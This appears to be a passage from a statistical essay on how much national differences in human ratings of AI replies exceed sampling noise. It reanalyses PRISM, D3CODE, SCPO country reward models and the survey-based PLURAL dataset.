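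Most of the improvement came from the human correction, not from choosing which groups to sample more heavily. For people aged 50 and over, the new sampling method had an average error of 5.2 points, compared with 5.6 for choosing ratings at random. With only 20 trials, this small advantage could be due to chance. Across all age groups, the new method did worse than random choice, with an average error of 6.0 points compared with 3.9.

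The correction works for a country estimate only if the human ratings come from that country. The number of raters still limits its precision, because the gap between a rater's answer and the model's prediction varies from rater to rater. If those gaps vary as much as the raters' answers do, the generated answers don't make the estimate more precise. If a country has no raters, the analyst can't measure the model's bias there and has to assume that it resembles the bias elsewhere. To test that assumption, the analyst can hide the raters from each well-sampled country in turn, predict that country's figure with and without the generated answers, and compare both predictions with the hidden raters' answers.

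## How much of the reported national difference is more than noise

Partial pooling requires an estimate of how much countries really differ. Published figures usually vary more than the countries do, because sampling error adds variation. An analyst can estimate the real variation by calculating how much sampling error alone would produce and subtracting that from the total.

### Subtracting the noise

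Suppose the figures for 30 countries have a standard deviation of 9 points, and each figure comes from 40 raters who made one choice each. Sampling errors are unrelated to the true figures, so the two variances add up:

observed variance = between-country variance + average sampling variance.

The observed variance is 9² = 81, and the sampling variance for 40 raters is 62.5 (the square of 7.9 points). The true between-country variance is therefore about 81 − 62.5 = 18.5, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Real differences between countries account for 18.5/81, or 23%, of the variance in the table.

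The estimated spread of 4.3 points is very uncertain. The overall test described earlier gives X² = 37.6, below the 42.6 needed for significance, so the data cannot rule out that all 30 countries have the same true figure. If the true figures follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their spread runs from 0 to 9.2 points. Thirty identical countries would produce an estimate of 4.3 points or more in about 13% of datasets. If the true spread were 4.3 points, the observed variance would fall below the sampling variance in about one dataset in five, giving an estimate of zero.

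The table shows how the design affects this uncertainty. In every row the true spread is 4.3 points, and the observed spread is the average result a true spread of that size would produce. The row with 20 choices assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.1.

| Design | Sampling error | Share of variance that is real | 95% interval for the true spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 countries, 40 raters, 1 choice each | 7.9 points | 23% | 0 to 9.2 points |
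| 100 countries, 40 raters, 1 choice each | 7.9 points | 23% | 0 to 6.8 points |
| 30 countries, 40 raters, 20 choices each | 3.0 points | 67% | 2.9 to 6.4 points |
| 30 countries, 300 raters, 1 choice each | 2.9 points | 69% | 2.9 to 6.3 points |
| 5 countries, 3,000 raters, 1 choice each | 0.9 points | 96% | 2.5 to 12.6 points |

If five countries each have a very large sample of raters, almost all the variation between the five countries' results is real, but five countries are too few to show how much countries in general differ.

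The true variance between countries is estimated by subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance, so any error in the sampling variance changes the estimate by the same amount. Suppose 30 countries have identical preferences, and 40 raters in each make 20 choices apiece. An analyst who treats each country's 800 choices as independent will subtract too little, estimate a true spread of about 2.4 points, and conclude that two-thirds of the variance is real. The usual formula for sampling variance, p̂(1 − p̂)/n, is also too low on average, especially in small samples. With nine raters per country, this bias alone would create a false spread of about 5.6 points. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias. When sample sizes vary as much as they do in PRISM, a multilevel model is better than subtraction because it gives more weight to well-sampled countries.

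The analyst can check this without the formula by splitting each country's raters into two random halves, calculating every country's figure in each half, and correlating the two sets of figures. In the illustration, the expected correlation r is 0.13. Since each half has only 20 raters, the analyst converts r to the value for the full sample with 2r/(1 + r), which again gives 23%. The check also works with repeated judgements, as long as all of a person's judgements go in the same half. With 30 countries, though, a correlation of 0.13 has a confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.47.

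Subtraction removes only sampling error. If one country's raters are mostly students and another's are mostly retired, or if the two groups chose different topics or use the rating scale differently, the resulting gap remains in the estimate of real variation between countries. The gap would probably reappear with new raters recruited the same way, but it might not exist between the two populations.

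### Knowing that countries differ without knowing which ones

If 23% of the observed variance between countries is real, then for two of the 30 countries picked at random, the one with the higher observed figure will also have the higher true figure about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 300 raters per country, this rises to 81%.

Adding countries makes it easier to show that differences exist, but it does not make any country's figure more reliable. With 40 raters per country and a true spread of 4.3 points, the overall test has a 28% chance of detecting a difference among 30 countries. With 200 groups of the same size, that chance would rise to 83%, but the observed order of any two groups would still be wrong about a third of the time.

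Agarwal and colleagues had this difficulty with only three countries. Across India, Japan and Brazil, people preferred the adapted model 66% of the time, clearly above chance. The separate results for India and Japan were also significant, but Brazil's 58% was not. The overall result is good evidence that adaptation helped, but it leaves open whether adaptation helped Brazilians. The lack of significance in Brazil also does not show that Brazilians differ from Indians.

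### How much culture adds to safety ratings

The broadest evidence on AI safety ratings comes from *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, which reanalyses eight datasets. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether adding a rater's cultural zone improved a model that already had baselines for raters and items. They also measured how much adding the zones reduced the unexplained variance between raters. A 5% reduction would mean that cultural zone accounted for about 5% of the lasting differences between raters.

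| Dataset | Raters | p-value for cultural zone | Fall in variance between raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | under 0.001 | 18.4% |
| DICES-990 | 119 | 0.004 | 7.6% |
| D3CODE | 4,300 | under 0.001 | 5.2% |
| Severity | 1,400 | under 0.001 | 3.3% |
| DIVE | 636 | 0.003 | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | 505 | 0.34 | 1.7% |
| PRISM | 1,300 | 0.003 | 1.4% |
| CREHate | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.4% |

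The average fall is 5.1% across all eight datasets and 3.2% without CulturalFrames, where the fall is 18.4%. Raters from different cultures judged different images in CulturalFrames, so some of its fall may come from the images.

Age, gender and ethnicity do not fully explain the differences between cultural zones. When Saakyan and colleagues included those characteristics first, adding the zones still reduced the variance by 4.6% on average and improved the fit in six datasets. The zones had also improved the fit in six datasets without those characteristics, but that group included DIVE instead of CREHate. The effects of age and gender differed clearly between zones only in D3CODE, which is the largest dataset and the only one that balanced age and gender within each zone, so the analysis may have missed such differences in the other seven. These differences matter for multilevel regression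 and poststratification, whose simplest form assumes that age has the same effect everywhere.

An effect of this size can be highly significant and still be small compared with the error in one country's figure. In the earlier example, raters' long-run shares for reply A have a standard deviation of 16 points. If culture accounts for 5% of that variance, the cultures' true shares have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If it accounts for 1.4%, as in PRISM, the standard deviation is 1.9 points. The sampling error for 40 raters is 7.9 points if they make one choice each and 3.0 points if they make 20 each. The test of cultural zones in PRISM reached significance by combining evidence from about 1,300 people, more than contribute to any single country's figure.

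### Items on which cultures seem to disagree

Countries that differ little on average could still disagree strongly about particular items. To look for such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants using two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe while majorities in the others would call it safe.

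For each quadrant, the method first treats every possible unsafe rate as equally likely, then updates on the votes. If two of three raters call an item unsafe, the probability that most people in the quadrant would agree is 69%. If none of three raters in another quadrant calls it unsafe, the probability that most people there consider it safe is 94%. The product of the two probabilities is 64%, and the item counts as sensitive because this is above 50%.

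| Dataset | Items compared | Culturally sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 13.1% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% |
| D3CODE | 4,453 | 10.9% |
| Severity | 66 | 3.0% |

(NLPositionality had only nine items with enough votes to compare.)

This is the source of the estimate that roughly 10% of items would pass as safe without adequate cultural representation. Some of those items probably reflect chance. Suppose two quadrants hold identical views, with 30% of people in each calling an item unsafe. The method will label the item culturally sensitive about 17% of the time with three raters from each quadrant, and about 8% of the time with ten. Items that split both quadrants evenly are mislabeled more often, 22% of the time with three raters and 28% with ten, because small majorities easily fall on opposite sides. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the required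 probability from 50% to 70%, the share of sensitive items dropped to about 3%.

Chance does not explain all of the difference, however. DICES-990 has balanced numbers of raters from the United States and India, which fall into two different quadrants. If the two groups had identical views, each should be the only one to object about equally often. Raters in the traditional and survival-oriented quadrant were the only ones to object to 107 items, compared with 23 for raters in the other quadrant. This is strong evidence that the first group was stricter overall, but much weaker evidence about any particular item.

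One of the published examples from D3CODE is an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters in the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, while all five in the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. If all 13 raters had the same tastes and five happened to object, the chance that those five would be exactly the ones in the second quadrant is 1 in 1,287. But the dataset has more than 4,000 comments, so a few splits this clean could easily arise by chance. Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate and note that not every divide has a clear explanation.

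### People in the same country differ more than countries do

D3CODE has much larger national samples than PRISM. Nineteen of its 21 countries have at least 100 raters, and India has 444. South Korea has the fewest, with 43. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) found significant differences in these ratings between 25 of the 28 pairs of world regions. Average offensiveness scores were highest in the Arab region, at 1.19, and lowest in Oceania and the Chinese-influenced region, at 0.80.

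Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Most of the rest came from the comments themselves and from unexplained variation. Country and region together account for about 8% of the lasting differences between raters. This fits reasonably well with the 5.2% that Saakyan and colleagues attributed to cultural zones in the same data, since zones don't capture differences between the countries within them.

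Measures of agreement lead to a similar conclusion. In the paper introducing the dataset, Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among raters from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 among raters from different regions. Knowing that two people come from the same region therefore does little to help predict whether they will agree on a comment.

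Each regional average is also based on only two to four countries, and countries within a region differ from one another more than the regions do. Choosing different countries could therefore shift a regional average by about as much as the regions truly differ.

China had the most unusual ratings, with an average score below 0.6, while Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina were all above 1.2. With 176 Chinese raters, sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. Davani and colleagues suggest that it could reflect national norms about language or something peculiar to that pool of raters. Two-thirds of the Chinese raters were between 30 and 50, compared with half or fewer in every other country. The regional differences remained when the team left China out.

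Other conclusions were less stable. Raters in countries culturally closer to the United States tended to give lower offensiveness scores, but the p-value for this pattern was 0.18 with China included and 0.005 without it. A test of why countries differ has only 21 data points, one per country, however many people rated the comments, so a single unusual country can change the result.

The same limit affects a comparison between personal and national values. Raters who scored one point above their country's average on concern for preventing harm gave offensiveness scores 0.14 points higher, a clearly significant effect. A one-point difference between countries' averages went with a larger increase of 0.27 points, but that effect was not significant. Davani and colleagues take this to mean that national values have less impact than individual ones. The data are also compatible with a larger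 national effect that 21 countries are too few to measure precisely.

### Large differences on one question and almost none on another

The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is closer to the problem of choosing chatbot replies. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries, with each sample matched to the country's population on characteristics including age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four replies to each. One was a language model's default reply, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent opposite sides of a value scale and a balanced position between them.

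The two main scales, traditional–secular and survival–self-expression, were used to define the quadrants. They account for more than 70% of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, but in this study they did not explain differences between countries. The distributions of preferences were very similar in all five countries, and people differed widely within each one. The researchers suggest that the countries looked alike because the requests were everyday and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey covers subjects such as God, abortion and national pride.

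Their method may also have hidden some differences. The main analysis left out every choice of the default reply, which usually leaned towards secular or self-expression values. People chose that reply much more often in some countries than in others:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default reply |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
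| India | 35% |

Leaving it out therefore removed more secular and self-expression choices from the American data than from the Indian data, and could have made the two countries look more alike.

The share of people choosing the default reply has a standard deviation of 9.7 points across the five countries. With 3,000 people per country, sampling error is below one point, so it explains very little of this variation, but the cause of the rest is less clear. The replies were written in English, and people in France, Italy and Brazil and half of those in India read translations, which may have made some replies less natural. Careless answers could also contribute, because people who click at random choose each reply 25% of the time and would pull a country's share down towards 25%. Five countries are also too few to show how much countries vary in general, and the 95% interval for the standard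 deviation among countries like these runs from about 6 to 28 points.

### Country compared with age, education and income

Knowing a person's country may tell us little about them, but still more than knowing their age or gender. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares World Values Survey answers between groups that differ in only one characteristic. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups have the same distribution of answers and rises as the distributions differ more.

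| Characteristic changed | Average divergence |
| --- | --- |
| Country | 0.478 |
| Education | 0.288 |
| Income | 0.281 |
| Age | 0.272 |
| Gender | 0.214 |

Small groups of raters will differ somewhat even if their populations agree, so the order of these figures is more informative than their absolute size. Country ranks first by a wide margin.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses the European Social Survey, in which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered questions about their values and opinions. The researchers put the same questions to ten language models and scored how closely each person's answers matched each model's. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income and religion, together explained about as much or less.

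The researchers also reweighted the countries to give them the same social make-up. The spread between countries fell by only 1% to 15%, much less than it should have if differences in education, age and so on had caused the national gaps.

The choice of questions mattered more. For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation on a set of 21 questions about basic personal values than on the broader set. The researchers suggest that the broader set, which covers subjects such as gender equality, may partly capture a country's current politics and media. A large national difference on one set of questions therefore doesn't reliably predict the size of the difference on another.

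These scores also depend on how the language models answered. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined 180 survey questions asked in 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, differences between the countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted language models' answers by more than that. The format of the questions could therefore change how close a country appears to a model, even though its people's answers stayed the same.

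*People Are Not Just Their Countries* describes a dispute among researchers who study values. One side argues that values vary much more within countries than between them, and the other argues that nations shape values more than demographic groups do. Both claims can be true. In D3CODE, country and region account for only a small part of the differences between people, but age and gender account for even less. Adding age and gender to Saakyan and colleagues' basic model reduced the variance between raters by only 0.8%, compared with 5.2% for cultural zones.

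### Whether psychological effects vary between countries

Average opinions can differ greatly between countries even when people respond the same way to a change in what they are rating. For example, raters in two countries might disagree about how offensive a comment is, yet both groups might find it more offensive with a swear word added.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Innes-Ker and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published psychology findings to test how consistent they were across samples and countries. It included 15,305 people from 125 samples in 36 countries and territories, and each finding was tested in about half of the samples. The paper reports that the size of an effect depended more on which finding was being tested than on who took part or where. Exploratory comparisons found little difference between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and others.

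This is a good reason not to assume that every result changes with culture, but modest differences could have gone undetected. The samples averaged about 120 people. If a typical finding compared two equal groups in 60 such samples, and its true effect varied between samples by 0.1 standard deviations, an overall test would detect that variation only about half the time.

It is unclear whether preferences between AI replies behave more like these effects or like average opinions. Choosing between two replies is a comparison, so a general habit of giving high or low scores should cancel out. But if the replies express different values, choices could vary between countries as much as opinions do.

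### What these shares imply for a country figure

The studies measure different things, but they can all help answer a practical question: if country explains a given share of the differences between people, how reliable is a figure based on a few dozen of them? Let c be that share and n the number of raters in each country. The share of the variance in country figures that is real is

nc / (1 + (n − 1)c).

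| Source of c | Country's share of differences between people | Real variance, 9 raters | Real variance, 40 raters | Real variance, 300 raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration, one choice each | 0.7% | 6% | 23% | 69% |
| PRISM, cultural zones | 1.4% | 11% | 36% | 81% |
| Eight safety datasets, average for zones | 5.1% | 33% | 68% | 94% |
| European survey, lowest of ten models | 7.3% | 41% | 76% | 96% |
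| D3CODE, country and region | 8% | 44% | 78% | 96% |
| European survey, highest of ten models | 27.8% | 78% | 94% | 99% |

The rows for PRISM and the eight datasets are approximate. They omit differences between countries in the same zone, and including those would raise the real share. They also assume that each person gave enough ratings to show their lasting tendency, which is optimistic for PRISM, where each rater had about six conversations.

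Forty raters can therefore capture most of the real variation when each person rates many items and countries differ as much as they do in D3CODE. Even then, about one in six pairs of countries would appear in the wrong order. For a single choice between two replies, or a dataset in which culture matters as little as it seems to in PRISM, most of the variation between figures based on 40 raters is noise. With nine raters, more than half of the variation is noise in every row except the last.

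The part of the national difference that is more than noise also includes differences in how people use rating scales. In the social surveys that Van Dijk and colleagues analysed, country explained 11% to 12% of the variation in people's tendency to agree or choose extreme answers. That is more than the 8% for country and region in D3CODE, so differences in how people use the scale could account for a good part of the national differences there.

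### How many published differences would survive correction

None of these studies counts how many published country differences remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but some correct their own results. Cultural zones remained significant in six of eight datasets. In D3CODE, raters in six of the eight regions agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders before correction. Three regions remained significant afterwards: North America, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. The three that lost significance may still differ, since correction also removes some real differences.

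The original analyses give reason for caution. Of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined, only D3CODE included a multilevel analysis of how culture affected disagreement. Two of the other original studies relied on averages or majority votes.

For many published tables, readers can make their own estimate:

1. Calculate the variance of the country figures.
2. Calculate each country's sampling variance from its number of raters, allowing for repeated judgements.
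3. Subtract the average sampling variance from the variance of the figures.
4. Divide the result by the variance of the figures to get the share that is real.

The second step is often the hardest, because it requires the number of raters in each country and some idea of how consistent each rater's judgements are. If a paper reports only the total number of ratings, the calculation will make the national differences look more reliable than they are.

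## What small country samples do to the models chosen or trained on them

When a developer chooses or trains a model using ratings from a few dozen people in a country, sampling error affects the replies that everyone in that country receives. Choosing among existing models is the simpler case, and PRISM tested it directly.

### Ten people choosing a model for everyone

Kirk and colleagues treated their census-balanced American sample as a population and repeatedly drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from it. Each group chose the model, out of 21, that its members had rated highest on average. The team then looked up how the whole sample had rated that model.

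The smaller the group, the more likely it was to choose a model that the population rated lower. The pattern was similar in the British sample, and when the team used how often people picked each model rather than its average score.

In a group of ten, only about six people have rated any one model, so the top-rated model is often a mediocre one whose raters happened to be generous. Suppose the 21 models' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 8 points, and people's ratings of any one model have a standard deviation of 25. Someone who knew the true averages could typically pick a model 15 points better than the average model.

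| People choosing | Raters per model | Winner's lead over the average model, in the group's ratings | Winner's true lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 24 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 13 | 20 points | 11 points |
| 50 | 32 | 17 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 63 | 16 points | 14 points |

The group of ten makes the worst choice, but that choice looks the best when judged by the group's own ratings. A developer who evaluates the winner with the same ratings used to select it won't notice the problem.

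Who is in the group also matters. Groups of 100 men chose worse models for the American population than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the whole population at least as well as those chosen by groups drawn from everyone, but non-white people liked these models less. Kirk and colleagues warn that these comparisons may partly reflect the topics each group talked about.

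Better sampling cannot make one model suit everybody. When the most popular model was among the four shown to American raters, they chose it at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most raters still preferred another model.

Kirk and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train a separate model on each group's feedback, which they could not do. Oh and colleagues tried training on small national groups.

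### Training a reward model for one country

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) starts from a general reward model trained on broad preference data. For each of seven PRISM countries, the researchers trained this model further, using two extra steps, on pairs of replies that the country's raters had scored.

SCPO first filters the pairs. For each pair, the general model estimates the probability p that people will prefer the reply the rater chose. SCPO keeps the pair only if p is below a threshold, normally 0.5, so the remaining pairs are those where the rater's choice differs from the model's prediction. The filter is meant to remove universal preferences that the model already captures and keep those distinctive to the country.

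The second step gives each remaining pair a weight, which in the basic version is

weight = p/(1 − p), up to a maximum of 1.

A pair with p = 0.4 gets a weight of 0.67, and one with p = 0.05 gets only 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that mild disagreement with the general model may be a subtle cultural difference, but a label that strongly contradicts it is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme opinion.

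The experiments used two general models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the much larger Tülu 3. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted which reply new raters from the same country would prefer, averaged over the seven countries. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training on the country's data | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
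| Ordinary training on all pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Filtering alone made both models worse than guessing. A model that reversed every prediction of the general model would score about 41% with OpenAssistant and 37% with Tülu 3, so the filtered models had moved a long way towards reversing its predictions. Weighting prevents most of this by giving the strongest contradictions little influence.

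Country data hardly helped with Tülu 3, whatever the method. With OpenAssistant, ordinary training added 3.6 points, and SCPO added another 0.6, or 1.3 after tuning.

### A test on about ten people per country

Oh and colleagues held out 15% of each country's raters for testing, or roughly 8 to 13 people per country. No rater's data appeared in both the training and test sets, so the models were tested on new people. But the gains are small compared with the uncertainty from testing on so few.

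The paper's headline improvement of up to seven points comes from Mexico, where accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.7%. These percentages correspond to a test set of 122 pairs, so the gain is about eight more correct predictions, on pairs from about ten people. If two reward models make different predictions for one pair in five, the margin of error on the difference between their accuracies is about eight points with 122 independent pairs. The real margin is wider because pairs from the same rater are not independent.

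Mexico also accounts for untuned SCPO's advantage. Without Mexico, untuned SCPO averages 61.9% with OpenAssistant, compared with 62.3% for ordinary training. Tuned SCPO still leads by 1.1 points. However, the paper describes only a training set and a test set, and it reports accuracy on the test raters when comparing settings, so some of the tuned gain may come from picking settings that happened to suit those raters.

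The error bars in the appendix are much narrower than these margins. For ordinary training in Chile, the result is 60.03 ± 0.14. The team ran each setting three times, changing only the random order of the training data, and the error bars appear to measure the variation between those runs. Some are ±0.00, which would be impossible if they measured variation between people. Repeating the training gives nearly the same result, but the error bars don't show how much the result would change with ten different Chileans. The team could estimate that by resampling the test raters, keeping each person's pairs together. Recruiting different training raters would add still more variation.

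Oh and colleagues report that SCPO beat ordinary training in six of seven countries. That count includes every country where at least one of SCPO's three variants won. If all four methods were equally good, at least one variant would beat ordinary training by chance in about five of the seven countries.

They also tested four of the country models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions with each country's answers. The average similarity between the models' scores and the national answers rose from 83% to 90%, which is better evidence because it does not depend on ten PRISM raters. But the team chose those countries because SCPO had done best there in the first test. The models for Chile, Mexico and Canada also all ended up with 92% to 93% similarity, which could reflect a general change in how they score survey answers. Comparing Chile's model with Mexican and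 Canadian answers would help show whether it had learned anything specific to Chile.

A model trained on everyone's data would be harder to beat than the general one. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on pooled PRISM data from 1,113 people, ignoring country, and it predicted the preferences of 278 new people with 64.0% accuracy. That is slightly better than any of SCPO's averages, though the comparison is rough because the base model and test raters were different. In PRISM-X, the follow-up with returning raters, Kirk and colleagues found that training on pooled preferences produced most of the improvement. After seeing one reply from each of four models, people chose the pooled model 28.5% of the time and one tailored to their own past ratings 31.8%. If a person's own ratings add this little, ratings from 50 people in the same country may not add much either.

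### Why disagreements collect errors

Suppose a country's people truly differ from the general model on 10% of pairs, and random errors flip 20% of labels because raters were careless or moved a slider slightly too far. The table shows the result for 100 pairs.

| True preference | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the general model (90 pairs) | 72 | 18 |
| Different from the general model (10 pairs) | 8 | 2 |

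The filter keeps the 26 pairs whose labels disagree with the general model. Eight of these are genuine differences, and the other 18 are labeling errors. The filter also discards two genuine differences because their labels were wrong and so matched the general model. As a result, 69% of the labels in the training set are wrong, compared with 20% in the full data.

In general, if d is the share of pairs on which the country truly differs and e is the share of flipped labels, the genuine share of the disagreements is

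d(1 − e) / [d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e].

This is above half only when d is larger than e. Filtering therefore works best for countries that are very different from the general model and have careful raters. It works worst when real differences are small, as they seem to be in PRISM.

Nobody knows the rate of flipped labels in PRISM, but there is evidence that it is not negligible. In 44 cases, a rater happened to receive identical replies from two or more models, and the scores the rater gave them differed by 5.8 points on average. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating gaps smaller than five to ten points as ties. But one of the example pairs published by Oh and colleagues counts as a preference with scores of 94 and 93.

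PRISM-X provides another check, because people both scored and ranked the same four conversations. The two methods agreed on the favourite in only 69% of trials and ordered about one in five pairs of models differently. If scores and rankings are equally error-prone and their errors are independent, each gets about 12% of pairs wrong. Among other human preference datasets, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 3.6% of labels as noise in one and 47.8% in another, although its automatic method may also flag sincere but unusual preferences.

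When the aim is to learn what a country prefers, a rater's personal taste has the same effect as a flipped label. If 60% of a country's people prefer reply A, a randomly chosen rater has a 40% chance of contradicting the majority, however carefully they answer. With e at 40% and d still at 10%, only 14% of the disagreements would reflect the country's majority.

Having several raters judge the same pair can help separate a national preference from one person's error or taste. In the example with 20% flipped labels, the majority vote of five raters would raise the genuine share from 31% to 64%, and that of nine raters would raise it to 85%. Researchers cannot take such votes from PRISM, because its raters wrote their own prompts. In the whole dataset, Kirk and colleagues found only 40 exact combinations of prompt and reply that more than one person had scored.

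Noise also changes what a reward model learns. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that deliberately swapping about 16% of the training labels halved the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected replies in DeBERTa-v3-base, the same kind of model as SCPO's smaller one. Halving the gap in a larger model took about 33%. As more labels were wrong, the rewards depended more on length, and a model trained on pure noise tended to score long replies higher. A model trained on a country's noisy labels could therefore make it seem that people there like long answers.

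Noise-removal methods make the opposite assumption to SCPO's filter. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts only the labels that the model being trained contradicts. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a general dataset, and that labels it strongly disagreed with tended to have a higher estimated chance of being flipped. This supports SCPO's weighting step, but it also shows that a reward model can disagree with many labels even when no national difference is involved. Removing noise from a small country's data could erase the preferences that the country model is supposed to learn.

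### What the random-filtering control shows

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some strong disagreements may be annotation errors. They define country-specific pairs only by disagreement with the general model, and say that showing these pairs represent authentic cultural values would require ethnographic research. They also warn that countries contain many cultures, and that English-language data may not represent what people prefer in Spanish or Hebrew.

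To check whether the filter helps, they compared it with random deletion. Both versions used weighting and kept 58% of the pairs. The filtered version averaged 63.7% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for random deletion and 61.1% for weighting without deletion. This is reasonable evidence that the filter selects more useful pairs than chance does, although the test again used data from about 70 people and a threshold that did well on that data.

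It is weaker evidence that those pairs are cultural. The threshold in this test was 0.7, so the general model mildly agreed with the rater on about 30% of the retained pairs. The filter may have helped by removing easy pairs that would have added nothing to training. The general model also makes mistakes about people everywhere, and correcting them would improve predictions for Chileans without capturing anything specific to Chile.

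A better control would be to train a model on another country's filtered pairs and test it on Chileans. If Mexican or Australian data worked equally well, the improvement would not be specific to Chile. A model that partially pools the country effects could use all the raters while allowing for differences between countries.

### Replacing raters with survey answers

Agarwal and colleagues avoided PRISM's small samples by building PLURAL from the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match that country's mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, choosing ones about how people should behave or what they should aim for.

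For each person and group of questions, a language model used the person's background and answers to write five situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice. Each situation came with a reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. A second step expanded the replies into normal chatbot answers, producing about 500,000 preference pairs.

Those pairs still come from only 2,000 people. With 100 respondents per country, the margin of error for an evenly split opinion is about 10 percentage points, and writing more scenarios from the same answers does not reduce it. But a larger version could be much more precise if it used the full national samples from the survey, whose respondents were not volunteers from a crowdwork site.

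Agarwal and colleagues trained models for five countries and compared their advice with GLOBE, a separate study of cultural values among middle managers. Training reduced the average distance from the country's GLOBE profile in every case, from 15.7% in Japan to 27.7% in India, where the distance fell from 1.30 to 0.94 on a seven-point scale. For India, they also trained on data based on fictional Indian characters instead of survey respondents. With about 5,000 pairs from each source, the distance fell by 7% with the fictional characters and 18% with the survey.

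However, the five trained models differed from one another by only 0.09 points on average, while the real country profiles differed by 0.49, so the models kept about 18% of the variation between countries. This similarity also limits how much of the improvement can be specific to each country. If India's model is about as far from the others as average, replacing it with another country's model would increase the distance from India's profile by at most about 0.09 points, and India would still get at least three-quarters of the improvement. A different training method kept 30% of the variation, so the data contain more national differences than the first models learned.

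In the human evaluation, Indian and Japanese participants judged which reply was more typical of values in their country, and they favoured the adapted model. The evaluation did not measure which reply they would rather receive. Agarwal and colleagues also asked which reply better matched the evaluators' own values, but set those answers aside because the sample was too small to represent a population. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the five-country dataset of human choices, PLURAL's model won 62% of comparisons in India and 52% in Brazil. The combined result did not differ significantly from chance.

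Using survey answers in this way assumes that people prefer advice that argues for their own values. Someone who puts family before work may still want an AI to explain both sides of a job offer. PLURAL cannot represent that wish, because it instructs the language model to take sides. In PRISM, raters scored the importance of an AI reflecting their values at an average of 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26. Their stated priorities for AI behaviour also correlated only weakly with the qualities they rewarded in conversation, although Kirk and colleagues say the design of the task may partly explain this.

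The method also depends on the language model correctly translating survey answers into realistic choices. In a manual check of 50 pairs, Agarwal and colleagues found that 98% followed the respondent's answers. This shows that the pairs reflect the survey, but not that the respondent would choose the "preferred" reply. If the language model consistently misapplies a value to everyday advice, the same error will appear in thousands of pairs.

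Even a group of raters too small to train a model could test this assumption. Forty people in a country could each judge 20 of its PLURAL pairs without being told which reply the survey answers supposedly favour. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, their judgments would estimate how often people choose that reply to within about six percentage points, enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from guessing.
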